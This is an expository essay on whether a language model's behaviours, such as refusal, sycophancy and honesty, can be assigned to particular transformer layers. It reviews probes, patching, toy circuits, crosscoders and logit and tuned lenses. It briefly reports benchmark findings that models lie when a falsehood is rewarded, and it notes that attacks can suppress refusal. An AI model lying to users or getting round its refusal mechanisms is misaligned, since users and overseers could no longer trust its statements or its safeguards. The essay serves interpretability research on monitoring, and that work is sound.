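# Can a Language Model's Behavior Be Assigned to a Layer?

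## What it means to say a behavior is in a layer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similarly built layers, often a few dozen. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such a stack, have published many reports that tie a behavior to a depth. A typical report places the refusal of harmful requests, or the habit of agreeing with the user, at or near layer 15 of some model. Engineers working on safety then use that number to choose where to attach a monitor, add a correction to the activations (the numbers a model computes while it runs), or retrain the weights (the numbers that training has fixed).

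"At layer 15" can mean at least five different things, though, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

### How a transformer adds up its answer

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream computes nothing itself, but layers pass information to one another by writing to it and reading from it.

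Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head reads the vectors at the current and earlier positions and writes a weighted mixture of them into the current position, so attention is how information gets from one token to another. The MLP treats every position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary token. The model converts the logits to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

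Since every part adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum:

h_L = h_0 + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_L

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, L is the number of layers, and c_ℓ is what the attention and MLP of layer ℓ added. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends this sum to the logits. Because the unembedding is linear, the logits are also a sum, with a separate term for every head and MLP. Normalization complicates this by rescaling the vector before each part receives it, so researchers usually treat the scale as a constant for the given input.

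Most confusion about layers comes from mixing up two quantities in that equation: the state after layer ℓ, h_ℓ, which is the sum of everything written so far, and the contribution of layer ℓ alone, c_ℓ. A finding about the state after layer 20 reflects the input and the contributions of all twenty layers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows the same effect with an invented two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If an experimenter records the neuron's output and inserts it into a run on random words, the model still produces "Prize". The head had no "Nobel" to copy in that run, but the recorded output already depends on what the head copied in the original run.

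The terms of the sum also depend on one another. Layer ℓ computes c_ℓ from the state before it, so deleting c_5 can change c_6 and every later term. A signal may also stay in the stream for many layers without affecting the output. Elhage and colleagues point out that information remains in the stream until a layer actively deletes it, and that the unembedding mostly interacts with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions.

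### Refusal, sycophancy and honesty as measurements

Researchers can assign to a layer only what they have measured, and their measurements are rougher than a word like "refusal" suggests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) searches replies of up to 512 tokens for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and counts a single match as a refusal. Because a phrase search does not measure harm, the paper also uses a separate classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to score the content for harm. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) instead measures refusal with one number, its log-odds, and checks freely generated text as a further step.

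Sycophancy, roughly the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, covers several behaviors. The review of earlier work in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) lists skewed feedback, backing down when asked only "are you sure?", adopting an opinion the user has stated, and repeating the user's mistakes. Other researchers separate praise from agreement. According to the review, nobody had tested whether responses to a stated opinion and to a bare "are you sure?" involve the same mechanism, so a layer found with one kind of prompt may play little part in the responses to other kinds.

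Honesty is harder still, because no single reply reveals it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is intended to be believed. They ask about a fact three times in neutral terms to find the model's belief, then put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood and compare its statement with that belief. Evasive answers do not count as lies. They score accuracy, the match between belief and fact, separately. Across 27 models, more training compute went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60). A layer where true and false statements are represented differently may therefore encode the model's beliefs about facts without affecting whether the model reports them.

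All three behaviors take many tokens to carry out. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines ten replies to harmful prompts in which "sorry" is the third token, but the token that begins the refusal ("cannot", or the first half of "can't" or "don't") is the seventh. The model runs through all its layers for each token, so the depth at which refusal appears has to be measured separately for each one. Most methods for tracing circuits, the subnetworks behind a behavior, explain one specific token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists behaviors that span many tokens among the field's unsolved problems.

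### Five location claims

The sentence "refusal is in layer 15" may mean any of the following:

- An observer can tell from the activations at layer 15 whether the model will refuse. The behavior is readable there.
- Layer 15 itself adds the refusal signal to the stream. The layer writes it.
- Without layer 15 the model no longer refuses. The layer is necessary.
- The activity of layer 15 is enough to bring a refusal about. The layer is sufficient.
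- The weights of layer 15 hold what the model learned about refusing. The layer stores it.

Readability is the easiest to establish. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations at each layer and look for the layer where it is most accurate. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), a probe on the residual stream of Google's Gemma-3 separates sycophantic from other outputs with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. This is strong evidence that the layer contains the information, but weak evidence that the behavior is located there. A probe in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) scored 100% at every one of the 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, while intervening along a related direction had its largest effect at layer 5. Sometimes a readable signal has no reliable effect at any layer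 the experimenters test. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction at layer 18 of a Gemma model tracked whether earlier gains and losses in a gambling scenario had been realized, but pushing activations along it did not reliably change the risks the model took.

To show that a layer writes a signal, one has to look at its contribution, meaning what it adds to the residual stream. In the Gemma-3 study, probes on MLP activations peaked around layer 10, at 97.3%, five layers before the peak for probes on the stream's state. A signal in a layer's contribution may still not be new, since the layer can copy something the stream already held.

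Necessity and sufficiency are causal claims, and Barez and colleagues score both. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of performance with the component removed to performance with the model intact. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when everything outside the component is set to neutral values. A looser test of sufficiency inserts the component's activity into a run that lacks the behavior and lets later layers change in response. Neither property implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. If an output requires both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one to a run that lacks both does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but removing only one from an intact run has no effect.

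Sufficiency and necessity can differ just as widely in real measurements. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) isolated eight directions for each of three modes of sycophancy. The directions for one mode scored 0.98 on sufficiency, but necessity stayed below 0.07 for all three modes. Even several kinds of evidence together do not settle what a component does. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied a set of attention heads that the model Qwen needs for adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the leading head's activity over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. When Quirke moved that activity from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the addition answer became more likely, but the increase was even larger in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head carried general context from the prompt, not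 the instruction to add.

Storage differs from the other four claims because weights remain after a run ends, while activations do not. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to proposals that MLPs work as key-value memories holding factual associations. They add that information in a transformer is often present in many places, and that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Evidence for storage has to come from changing the weights or controlling where training stores information.

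Some papers deliberately make narrow claims about layers. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) claims only that the model performs a function consistently in certain layers under the prompting conditions tested. It says it does not mean that any layer is reserved for one function. Many claims about where a behavior is located would be easier to assess if they also stated the prompting conditions tested.

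### Four kinds of "distributed"

Papers tend to call a behavior distributed when no single layer accounts for it. The word covers situations that look quite different in an experiment.

A model may produce a behavior in stages, with one layer detecting harm and a later layer using that result. Removing any stage then breaks the behavior, so each stage can look like the behavior's only location. Quirke cautions against assuming cleanly separated stages, since a component can contribute at several points.

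A model may also hold redundant copies of the same mechanism. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one throw at a time would make it seem that neither child caused the break. In a variant called preemption, one cause suppresses the other, which takes effect only if the first is removed. Mueller knew of preemption in language models but of no confirmed case of copies acting at the same time, and thought that the effects of multiple causes usually just add up.

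In the third situation, the additive case, many components each contribute a little to the behavior. Each contribution is measurable, but researchers generally keep only components whose effect is above some cut-off, so they can miss almost all of a behavior made up of many small effects. The number of components varies by behavior. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* could rebuild the refusal signal at layer 15 from 699 of 260,956 candidate connections, about 0.3%, but needed a broader set for the sycophancy signal.

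Finally, a behavior can be spread over tokens. Earlier work found a direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal at the positions just after it. *HARC* (2026) builds on this work and derives a second pair of directions from the tokens of the response. It hypothesizes that a model may still represent harm while writing the response, even after an attack has suppressed refusal at the prompt. An experiment that examined only the last prompt token would miss this at every layer.

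### A toy model

Mueller suggested building small models with deliberate redundancy to see which methods find it. The one below is simple enough to work out by hand. At the last token of the prompt, it tracks a harm signal h (unrelated to the states h_ℓ above) and a refusal score s, both starting at 0.

On a harmful prompt, earlier tokens already carry the harm signal. An attention head in layer 8 copies it to the last token, in dimensions that the unembedding doesn't use, which sets h to 1. Layer 12 adds 3h to the score s. Layer 16 adds h × max(0, 3 − s), which raises s to 3 if it is lower. The model refuses if the final value of s is above 2. No other layer changes h or s, and on a harmless prompt h stays 0.

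In a normal run on a harmful prompt, layer 12 raises s from 0 to 3, layer 16 adds 0 because s is already high enough, and the model refuses. The table applies the standard methods to this arithmetic. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers.

| Method | Result | Layer it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at the last token | s is 0 through layer 11 and 3 from layer 12 on | 12 |
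| Probe for harm at the last token | Fails through layer 7, succeeds afterwards | 8 and all later layers |
| Removing one layer at a time | Only the loss of layer 8 stops refusal | 8 |
| Removing layers 12 and 16 together | s stays 0 and refusal stops | 12 and 16, as a pair |
| Swapping in the last-token state from a harmless run | Refusal stops for a swap after layer 8 or any later layer | 8 and all later layers |
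| Adding 3 to s on a harmless prompt | The model refuses, wherever the addition happens | Any layer |
| Subtracting 3 from s on a harmful prompt | No effect before layer 16 has run; afterwards refusal stops | 16 and all later layers |

Every row is correct, and an author with only one of them could write an honest paper naming layer 8, 12 or 16.

Removing layers one at a time shows that only layer 8 is necessary, even though it just moves a number from one position to another and neither recognizes harm nor raises the refusal score. Layer 12 does raise the score, but removing it changes nothing because layer 16 then adds the missing 3. On a normal run, layer 12 preempts layer 16, which contributes 0, so the lens shows no change at layer 16 and removing it has no effect.

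The swap gives a flat line from layer 8 onward because it replaces the whole state. The state from the harmless run has h = 0 and s = 0, so the swap removes the harm signal and any score built on it, whether it comes at layer 9 or at the very end. The line does show where the effect begins, since a swap after layer 7 fails because layer 8 has yet to fetch the signal from the earlier tokens. Swapping a single layer's contribution is more selective. Placing layer 12's contribution from a harmful run in a harmless one produces a refusal, so that contribution is sufficient for refusal, though not necessary. Layer 8's contribution is both necessary and sufficient, as long as layer 12 is allowed to respond to it, and layer 16's is neither.

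Steering, or adding a chosen vector to the activations, gives the least information about which layer a behavior is in. An added 3 stays in the residual stream until the unembedding, so successful steering at layer 5 is not evidence that layer 5 is involved in refusal. Subtracting works differently, because layer 16 makes up any shortfall.

The toy's backup is unrealistically perfect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup components in real models usually restore only part of what was lost, so the original component's effect is still visible but looks smaller than it is. The toy also involves only a single decision at a single token, with no small contributions to add up.

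The weights of layers 12 and 16 both store the rule that harm leads to refusal. If layer 12 were retrained until it added nothing, the model would still refuse exactly as before. The information about which requests are harmful is stored in whatever produced the signal at the earlier tokens, not in layers 8, 12 or 16, and none of the experiments in the table examines where that signal comes from.

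## Why a residual network can spread one computation over many layers

The toy model has a backup at layer 16 by design. In a real model, training determines what each layer does, and the way the layers connect makes it easy for them to end up sharing or duplicating work. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers called residual networks (ResNets). Like a transformer's layers, a ResNet's blocks add their output to a running total instead of replacing it.

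### Eight paths through three blocks

Write f_ℓ for the function that block ℓ computes, so that its contribution is c_ℓ = f_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}). With three blocks, the final state is

h_3 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + f_3(h_2)

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, replace h_1 and h_2 with the sums they stand for, until only the input is left:

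h_3 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)) + f_3(h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)))

In a residual network with three blocks, information can go through or skip each block, which makes 2^3 = 8 paths. One path skips every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. Each added block doubles the number of paths. In a transformer, attention and the MLP usually add to the residual stream one after the other, so each layer counts as two blocks. A 32-layer model then has 64 blocks and 2^64 paths at a single token position, not counting the paths that attention creates between tokens.

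The expansion shows which paths information can take, but not how much goes through each. If the blocks were linear, the eight paths would be eight separate terms, and we could calculate how much of the output had gone through block 2. But real blocks are nonlinear, so block 3's response to the sum it receives generally differs from the total of its responses to the parts. The last term therefore doesn't split into one piece per path.

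Veit and colleagues argue that the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions, so losing one member does little harm. Deleting a block removes half the paths, whereas a network without skip connections has only one path, so deleting a block breaks it. Their trained residual networks tolerated deleted and reordered blocks, and they concluded that the paths depend little on one another.

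"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" also found that short paths supply most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training. In a network of 54 blocks, more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but nearly all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. In a check of this result, a new network trained with only 23 of the 54 blocks active in each batch of images had an error rate of 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network, which is not a significant difference.

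*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) compares shallower, wider networks with deeper ones, keeping the parameter count at 1.7 million. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions per block had an error rate of 6.42% on a standard image test, about the same as two 110-layer networks (6.61% and 6.37%). At 8 layers the error rose to 7.37%. So this task doesn't need 110 successive steps, but the result doesn't show that the 110-layer networks work like shallow ones inside.

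### One estimate, refined in steps

In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) pointed out that the ensemble argument doesn't explain why later blocks still work after an earlier block is deleted, even though the deletion changes the input to all of them.

"Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation" (Greff et al., 2017) proposes that a group of successive blocks, called a stage, works on a single set of features. The first block produces a rough estimate of the features, and the others refine it. If A is the value being estimated for a feature and a_k is the estimate after block k, the average of a_k − A over many inputs should be zero at every block in the stage. Removing one of the refining blocks then gives the later blocks a slightly less accurate estimate of the same features.

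Greff and colleagues tested this on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 images. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The fourth stage underestimated the final values. The shrinking spread is weak evidence. The value being estimated, A, is unknown, so a test needs a stand-in, most naturally the stage's final output. Measured against that output, the spread would also shrink if the blocks added unrelated terms, because a running sum of such terms gets closer to its total with each one.

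The two accounts explain much the same observations but differ on where the computation happens. If the paths form an ensemble, several of them each carry a version of the result, whereas if the blocks refine an estimate, a single result improves over a range of blocks. In the second case, refusal would be assigned to a range of layers, because a rough estimate can appear well before the layer where it is good enough to change the output.

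ResNets have visible stage boundaries where the size of the vectors changes. A transformer's residual stream normally keeps the same width throughout, so its architecture has no such boundaries. Both studies also concern image classifiers. Language models share the additive structure of those networks, but the measurements don't carry over.

### Features that persist or form across layers

In language models, the question is usually about features, meaning properties of the text that the model represents, often as directions in activation space. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from the AI company Anthropic, point out that two neighboring layers are almost parallel branches. The only difference is that the second can also read what the first wrote. For two blocks, the size of that difference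 is

Δ = f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)) − f_2(h_0)

If Δ is zero, block 2 writes the same thing whether or not block 1 has run, so the two could just as well run in parallel. If Δ is large, block 2 depends on block 1's result. With Δ near zero, two layers can each compute part of the same feature, and neither part need be recognizable alone. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. (Superposition in general means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over several neurons.)

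A feature can also persist in the stream long after a layer writes it. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features are present across five layers, and two of the later MLPs combine them into a third, which is present in the last three layers. Analyzing each layer separately gives 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features with many connections between them, while a simpler description would have three features.

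The usual tool for the layer-by-layer analysis is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild one layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A crosscoder does this for many layers with a single list:

z = ReLU(Σ_ℓ E_ℓ h_ℓ + b), and D_ℓ z + b_ℓ should come close to h_ℓ at every layer

The encoder matrices E_ℓ take input from all the layers, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, which gives the feature activations z. The decoder matrices D_ℓ then give each feature a separate direction at each layer. In a crosscoder, a feature therefore counts as the same across layers if it is active on the same text, even if its direction changes.

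On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder rebuilt the activations better than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, so the layers share a lot of structure. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Their directions changed considerably from layer to layer, which suggests that later layers do more than pass them along. Lindsey and colleagues note that the gradual build-up is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but also with one layer producing a feature and the next only amplifying it.

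The evidence for wide features has since weakened. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of each of four small language models and measured how many layers each feature uses. Judged by the size of its decoder vectors, the average feature spanned more than seven layers. When they instead blanked out one layer of the crosscoder's input at a time and checked whether the feature's activation changed, it depended on only about two. They roughly doubled that number with a new design that, among other changes, hides random layers during training. But the hiding penalizes features that rely on one layer, and Demou and colleagues note that its strength controls how many such features survive, so a feature's measured spread depends partly on how the crosscoder is trained.

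In *Circuit Tracing*, also from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They then run the model with these reconstructions in place of its MLPs, so the features causally affect its output. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

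On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produce a chain of Copenhagen features of length seven. The cross-layer version collapses this chain into features at layer 1. In diagrams for this prompt, the average path from input to output is 3.7 steps long with the separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Shorter paths make the diagrams much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the cross-layer replacement has a different causal structure from the model it imitates. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer diagram can't show.

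Each write to the residual stream still comes from one identifiable layer. A layer works less well as a unit of analysis, because "the layer where the model represents Copenhagen" could be layer 1 or several consecutive layers, depending on how the researcher groups the writes.

### Many explanations for one behavior

Many different sets of components may each reproduce a behavior perfectly. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one value for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

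They first ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, then tried to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. On average, 535.8 different readings fitted a circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to the neurons. They tested two of the 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT within the depth they allowed. A match meant that changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two algorithms.

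As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had just one circuit with one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

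Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why. Their XOR network is also limited as evidence about layers, because every circuit in it has to pass through both hidden layers. The 85 circuits differ in their neurons and connections but all have the same depth. Skip connections would add circuits that leave out whole layers.

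They discuss the possible reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts the behavior and lets people control it. Whether that is good enough depends on what the explanation is for. Monitoring only requires a layer where the signal is readable, but an edit meant to remove a behavior requires a complete explanation, because a second circuit could keep producing the behavior.

### Units cut from the weights

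*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the interpretability company Goodfire, looks for better units in the weights. It splits every weight matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. The pieces and a small remainder add up exactly to the original weights.

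For each token, a second network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The training procedure multiplies each piece by a factor between g and 1 and penalizes any change in the model's output. Some factors are random, and an optimizer picks others to change the output as much as possible. A piece with g = 0 therefore has to be removable in any combination with other unimportant pieces. This requirement catches pairs that cancel out, where removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it. Another penalty keeps the importance values as low as possible.

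The rule still leaves some ambiguity. In the toy model from the previous section, layer 8 would count as important, along with either layer 12 or layer 16, but the rule gives no reason to choose one of those two over the other.

Earlier versions of the method recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that didn't line up with layers. In the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces of attention that span several heads, but each piece belongs to a single weight matrix and so to a single layer. Only groups of pieces can cross layers, and the researchers rarely formed groups because the single pieces were usually interpretable already. The method's main results for a language model don't rely on such groups.

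Other recent work returns to MLP neurons as the unit of analysis, and each neuron sits in one layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. If neurons are good enough units, every part of a circuit has a definite layer, though the whole circuit may still span many layers.

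### What the order of layers rules out

Layers run in a fixed order, which limits how a computation can spread across them. Layer 20 can use what layer 10 wrote, but layer 10 can't use anything from layer 20 at the same token. Attention doesn't remove this limit, because a head in layer 10 reads the earlier tokens' vectors as they were when they entered layer 10. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only in the next run, through the token the model picked.

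Some computations must happen in sequence. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them into the answer. Yet a cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced both layers perfectly even though none of its second-layer features were active. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the answer, which skipped the intermediate step.

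This happens because the training objective penalizes every active feature but adds little penalty when an early feature writes to more layers, so a shortcut can incur a smaller penalty than the real sequence of steps. The post found signs of the same bias in Google's Gemma-2-2B, where a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers. Transcoders trained separately on each layer spread it fairly evenly over the model's depth. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma, but it means a diagram with few steps doesn't prove that the computation has few steps.

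The post also suggests a way to tell whether two layers are computing in steps or sharing the work. They are computing in steps if the first layer writes in a direction largely unrelated to the second layer's output, and the second layer depends on what the first wrote. They are sharing the work if both write the same feature and neither uses the other's result.

Training can also specialize layers by depth. Greff and colleagues' theory includes a version of this, since the level of representation changes from one stage to the next. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), which supports the ensemble view, also concludes that residual networks keep the advantage of depth. For transformers, Demou and colleagues cite work that divides processing into four broad phases, from assembling tokens into words to sharpening the final prediction, each tied to a range of layers.

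We cannot tell from theory exactly which layers perform a computation. Suppose a behavior takes two steps, one dependent on the other, in a model with 32 layers. If each step fits into one layer, there are 496 pairs of layers that respect the order. Training could produce any of these arrangements, split a step across several layers, or create a redundant copy of a step. Finding out which happened requires measuring the trained model. The results may differ between prompts because Δ depends on the input, so two layers can work in parallel on one prompt and in sequence on another.

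## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens, the tuned lens and probes

The measurements that take the least compute leave the trained model unchanged. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, saves the state after every layer, and applies a lens or a probe to each one. A lens turns a state into a prediction of the next token. A probe tests for a property the researcher has chosen, such as whether a statement is true. Both give a curve over the layers, but the behavior doesn't necessarily begin at the layer where the curve rises.

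### The logit lens

After layer ℓ, the later layers still have contributions to add, so the model's actual logits are

logits = W_U Norm(h_ℓ + c_{ℓ+1} + … + c_L)

where W_U is the unembedding and Norm the normalization just before it. The logit lens sets the later contributions to zero:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U Norm(h_ℓ)

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, using OpenAI's GPT-2. Readings from the early layers were nonsense or crude guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. A fairly good guess usually appeared somewhere in the middle layers, and later layers refined it. After the words "model with 175", for example, an intermediate layer gave "million", although the final prediction was a comma.

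The lens reads the state after a layer, which is the running total of the contributions up to that point. To see what one layer wrote, researchers apply the same readout to that layer's contribution alone, a method called direct logit attribution. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) compares the two methods for a choice between two tokens. If h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, c_ℓ is that layer's contribution, and v is the difference between the tokens' unembedding vectors, the lens gives Norm(h_ℓ)·v and attribution gives c_ℓ·v, up to the scale set by normalization. In the toy model from the first section, attribution gives 3 to layer 12 and 0 to every other layer, including layer 8, even though refusal depends on it.

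### Why early readings can be meaningless

nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors arbitrarily at each layer. The rotation loses no information, and the output stays the same, yet the unembedding makes no sense of the intermediate states. Only the last layer has to use the coordinates that the unembedding expects. Residual connections make it easy for a network to keep the same coordinates throughout, but they don't force it to.

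The logit lens works better on some models than on others. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even with an extended version of the logit lens. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read.

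Belrose and colleagues point to two possible causes of error in the logit lens. The lens leaves out what later layers add, which may be far from zero on average, and this would shift every reading. The model may also represent the same feature differently at different depths. To measure the overall shift, they averaged the probability of each vocabulary item over many texts and compared the lens's averages with the model's own. The gap was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the gap between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B was only 0.0068 bits.

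An early layer may therefore hold plenty of information even if its logit-lens output is unreadable. The depth at which logit-lens readings start to make sense depends partly on how closely each layer's coordinates match those of the final layer.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for both problems by applying a learned map to the state first:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

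The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of the missing contributions, and the matrix A_ℓ translates the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Together they form the translator for layer ℓ. Training leaves the model frozen and adjusts the translator to minimize the KL divergence between the final output and the lens's prediction:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) is the model's final probability for token v, and q(v) is the lens's probability for it. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions match. Since the target is the model's own output instead of the correct answer, training does not push the translator to learn facts that the model lacks.

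The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens at every depth, and with much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether it relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, then erased them from the model's state. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that was important for the lens was also important for the model.

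A lens can pass this test and still be misleading about the layer where a behavior arises, as the toy model shows. On a harmful prompt, the last token's state after layer 8 has a harm signal of 1 and a refusal score of 0. The model always ends up refusing from this state, so the translator can learn to add three times the harm signal to the score. The tuned lens then shows a refusal at layer 8, four layers before any layer raises the score. Erasing the harm signal changes both the lens's reading and the model's output, so the lens passes the test. Before layer 8, the last token's state is the same for harmful and harmless prompts, so the best translator can only give a constant refusal probability that matches how often the model refuses.

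Both effects appear in a large model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one prompt, the answer was "red" and the unstated intermediate step was the planet Mars. The logit lens showed word fragments below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, which crowded out "Mars". In roughly the first third of the model, the translator's matrix did almost nothing, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ alone. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input at those depths.

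They propose a Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained translator with an average derivative:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ, and JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = W_U Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The average runs over a thousand prompts and includes effects on both the current token and later ones. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, explains why this should work better than fitting a translator. A fitted translator picks up whatever usually follows from a state, including results that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures how a tiny push in one direction changes the output, and a push that small doesn't set off much of that further processing.

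On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens recovered the step most reliably and the tuned lens least. Yet the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, so accurate output prediction is a poor reason to trust a lens about where a computation happens. The Jacobian lens also reflects more than the present state, because its derivative passes through all the later layers. In the toy model, it too would connect the harm signal at layer 8 with refusal.

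### Do models guess frequent words first?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B while the models continued passages from Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia, they accounted for more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. Across the four models, later layers changed roughly 60–80% of the early top guesses. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model starts from word statistics and refines its guess as it takes in context.

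The logit lens shows the opposite, ranking rare tokens highest in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a failure of the lens. That is plausible, since rare tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary and random readings would mostly be rare tokens.

Gupta and colleagues' defense of the tuned lens is less convincing. They found that the average probability it gives each token matches the model's final average, but a lens that always returned the average output, whatever the state, would match it too. They also retrained the lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained one of the most common early guesses. So the dominance of frequent tokens in training doesn't explain the result, but the guesses could still come from b_ℓ and not from the state. The finding in Claude suggests that b_ℓ accounts for much of the result. It can't account for all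 of it in Gupta and colleagues' models, because b_ℓ alone would produce the same guess every time, and about 10% of their early guesses were outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Repeating the count without b_ℓ would show how much of the pattern remains.

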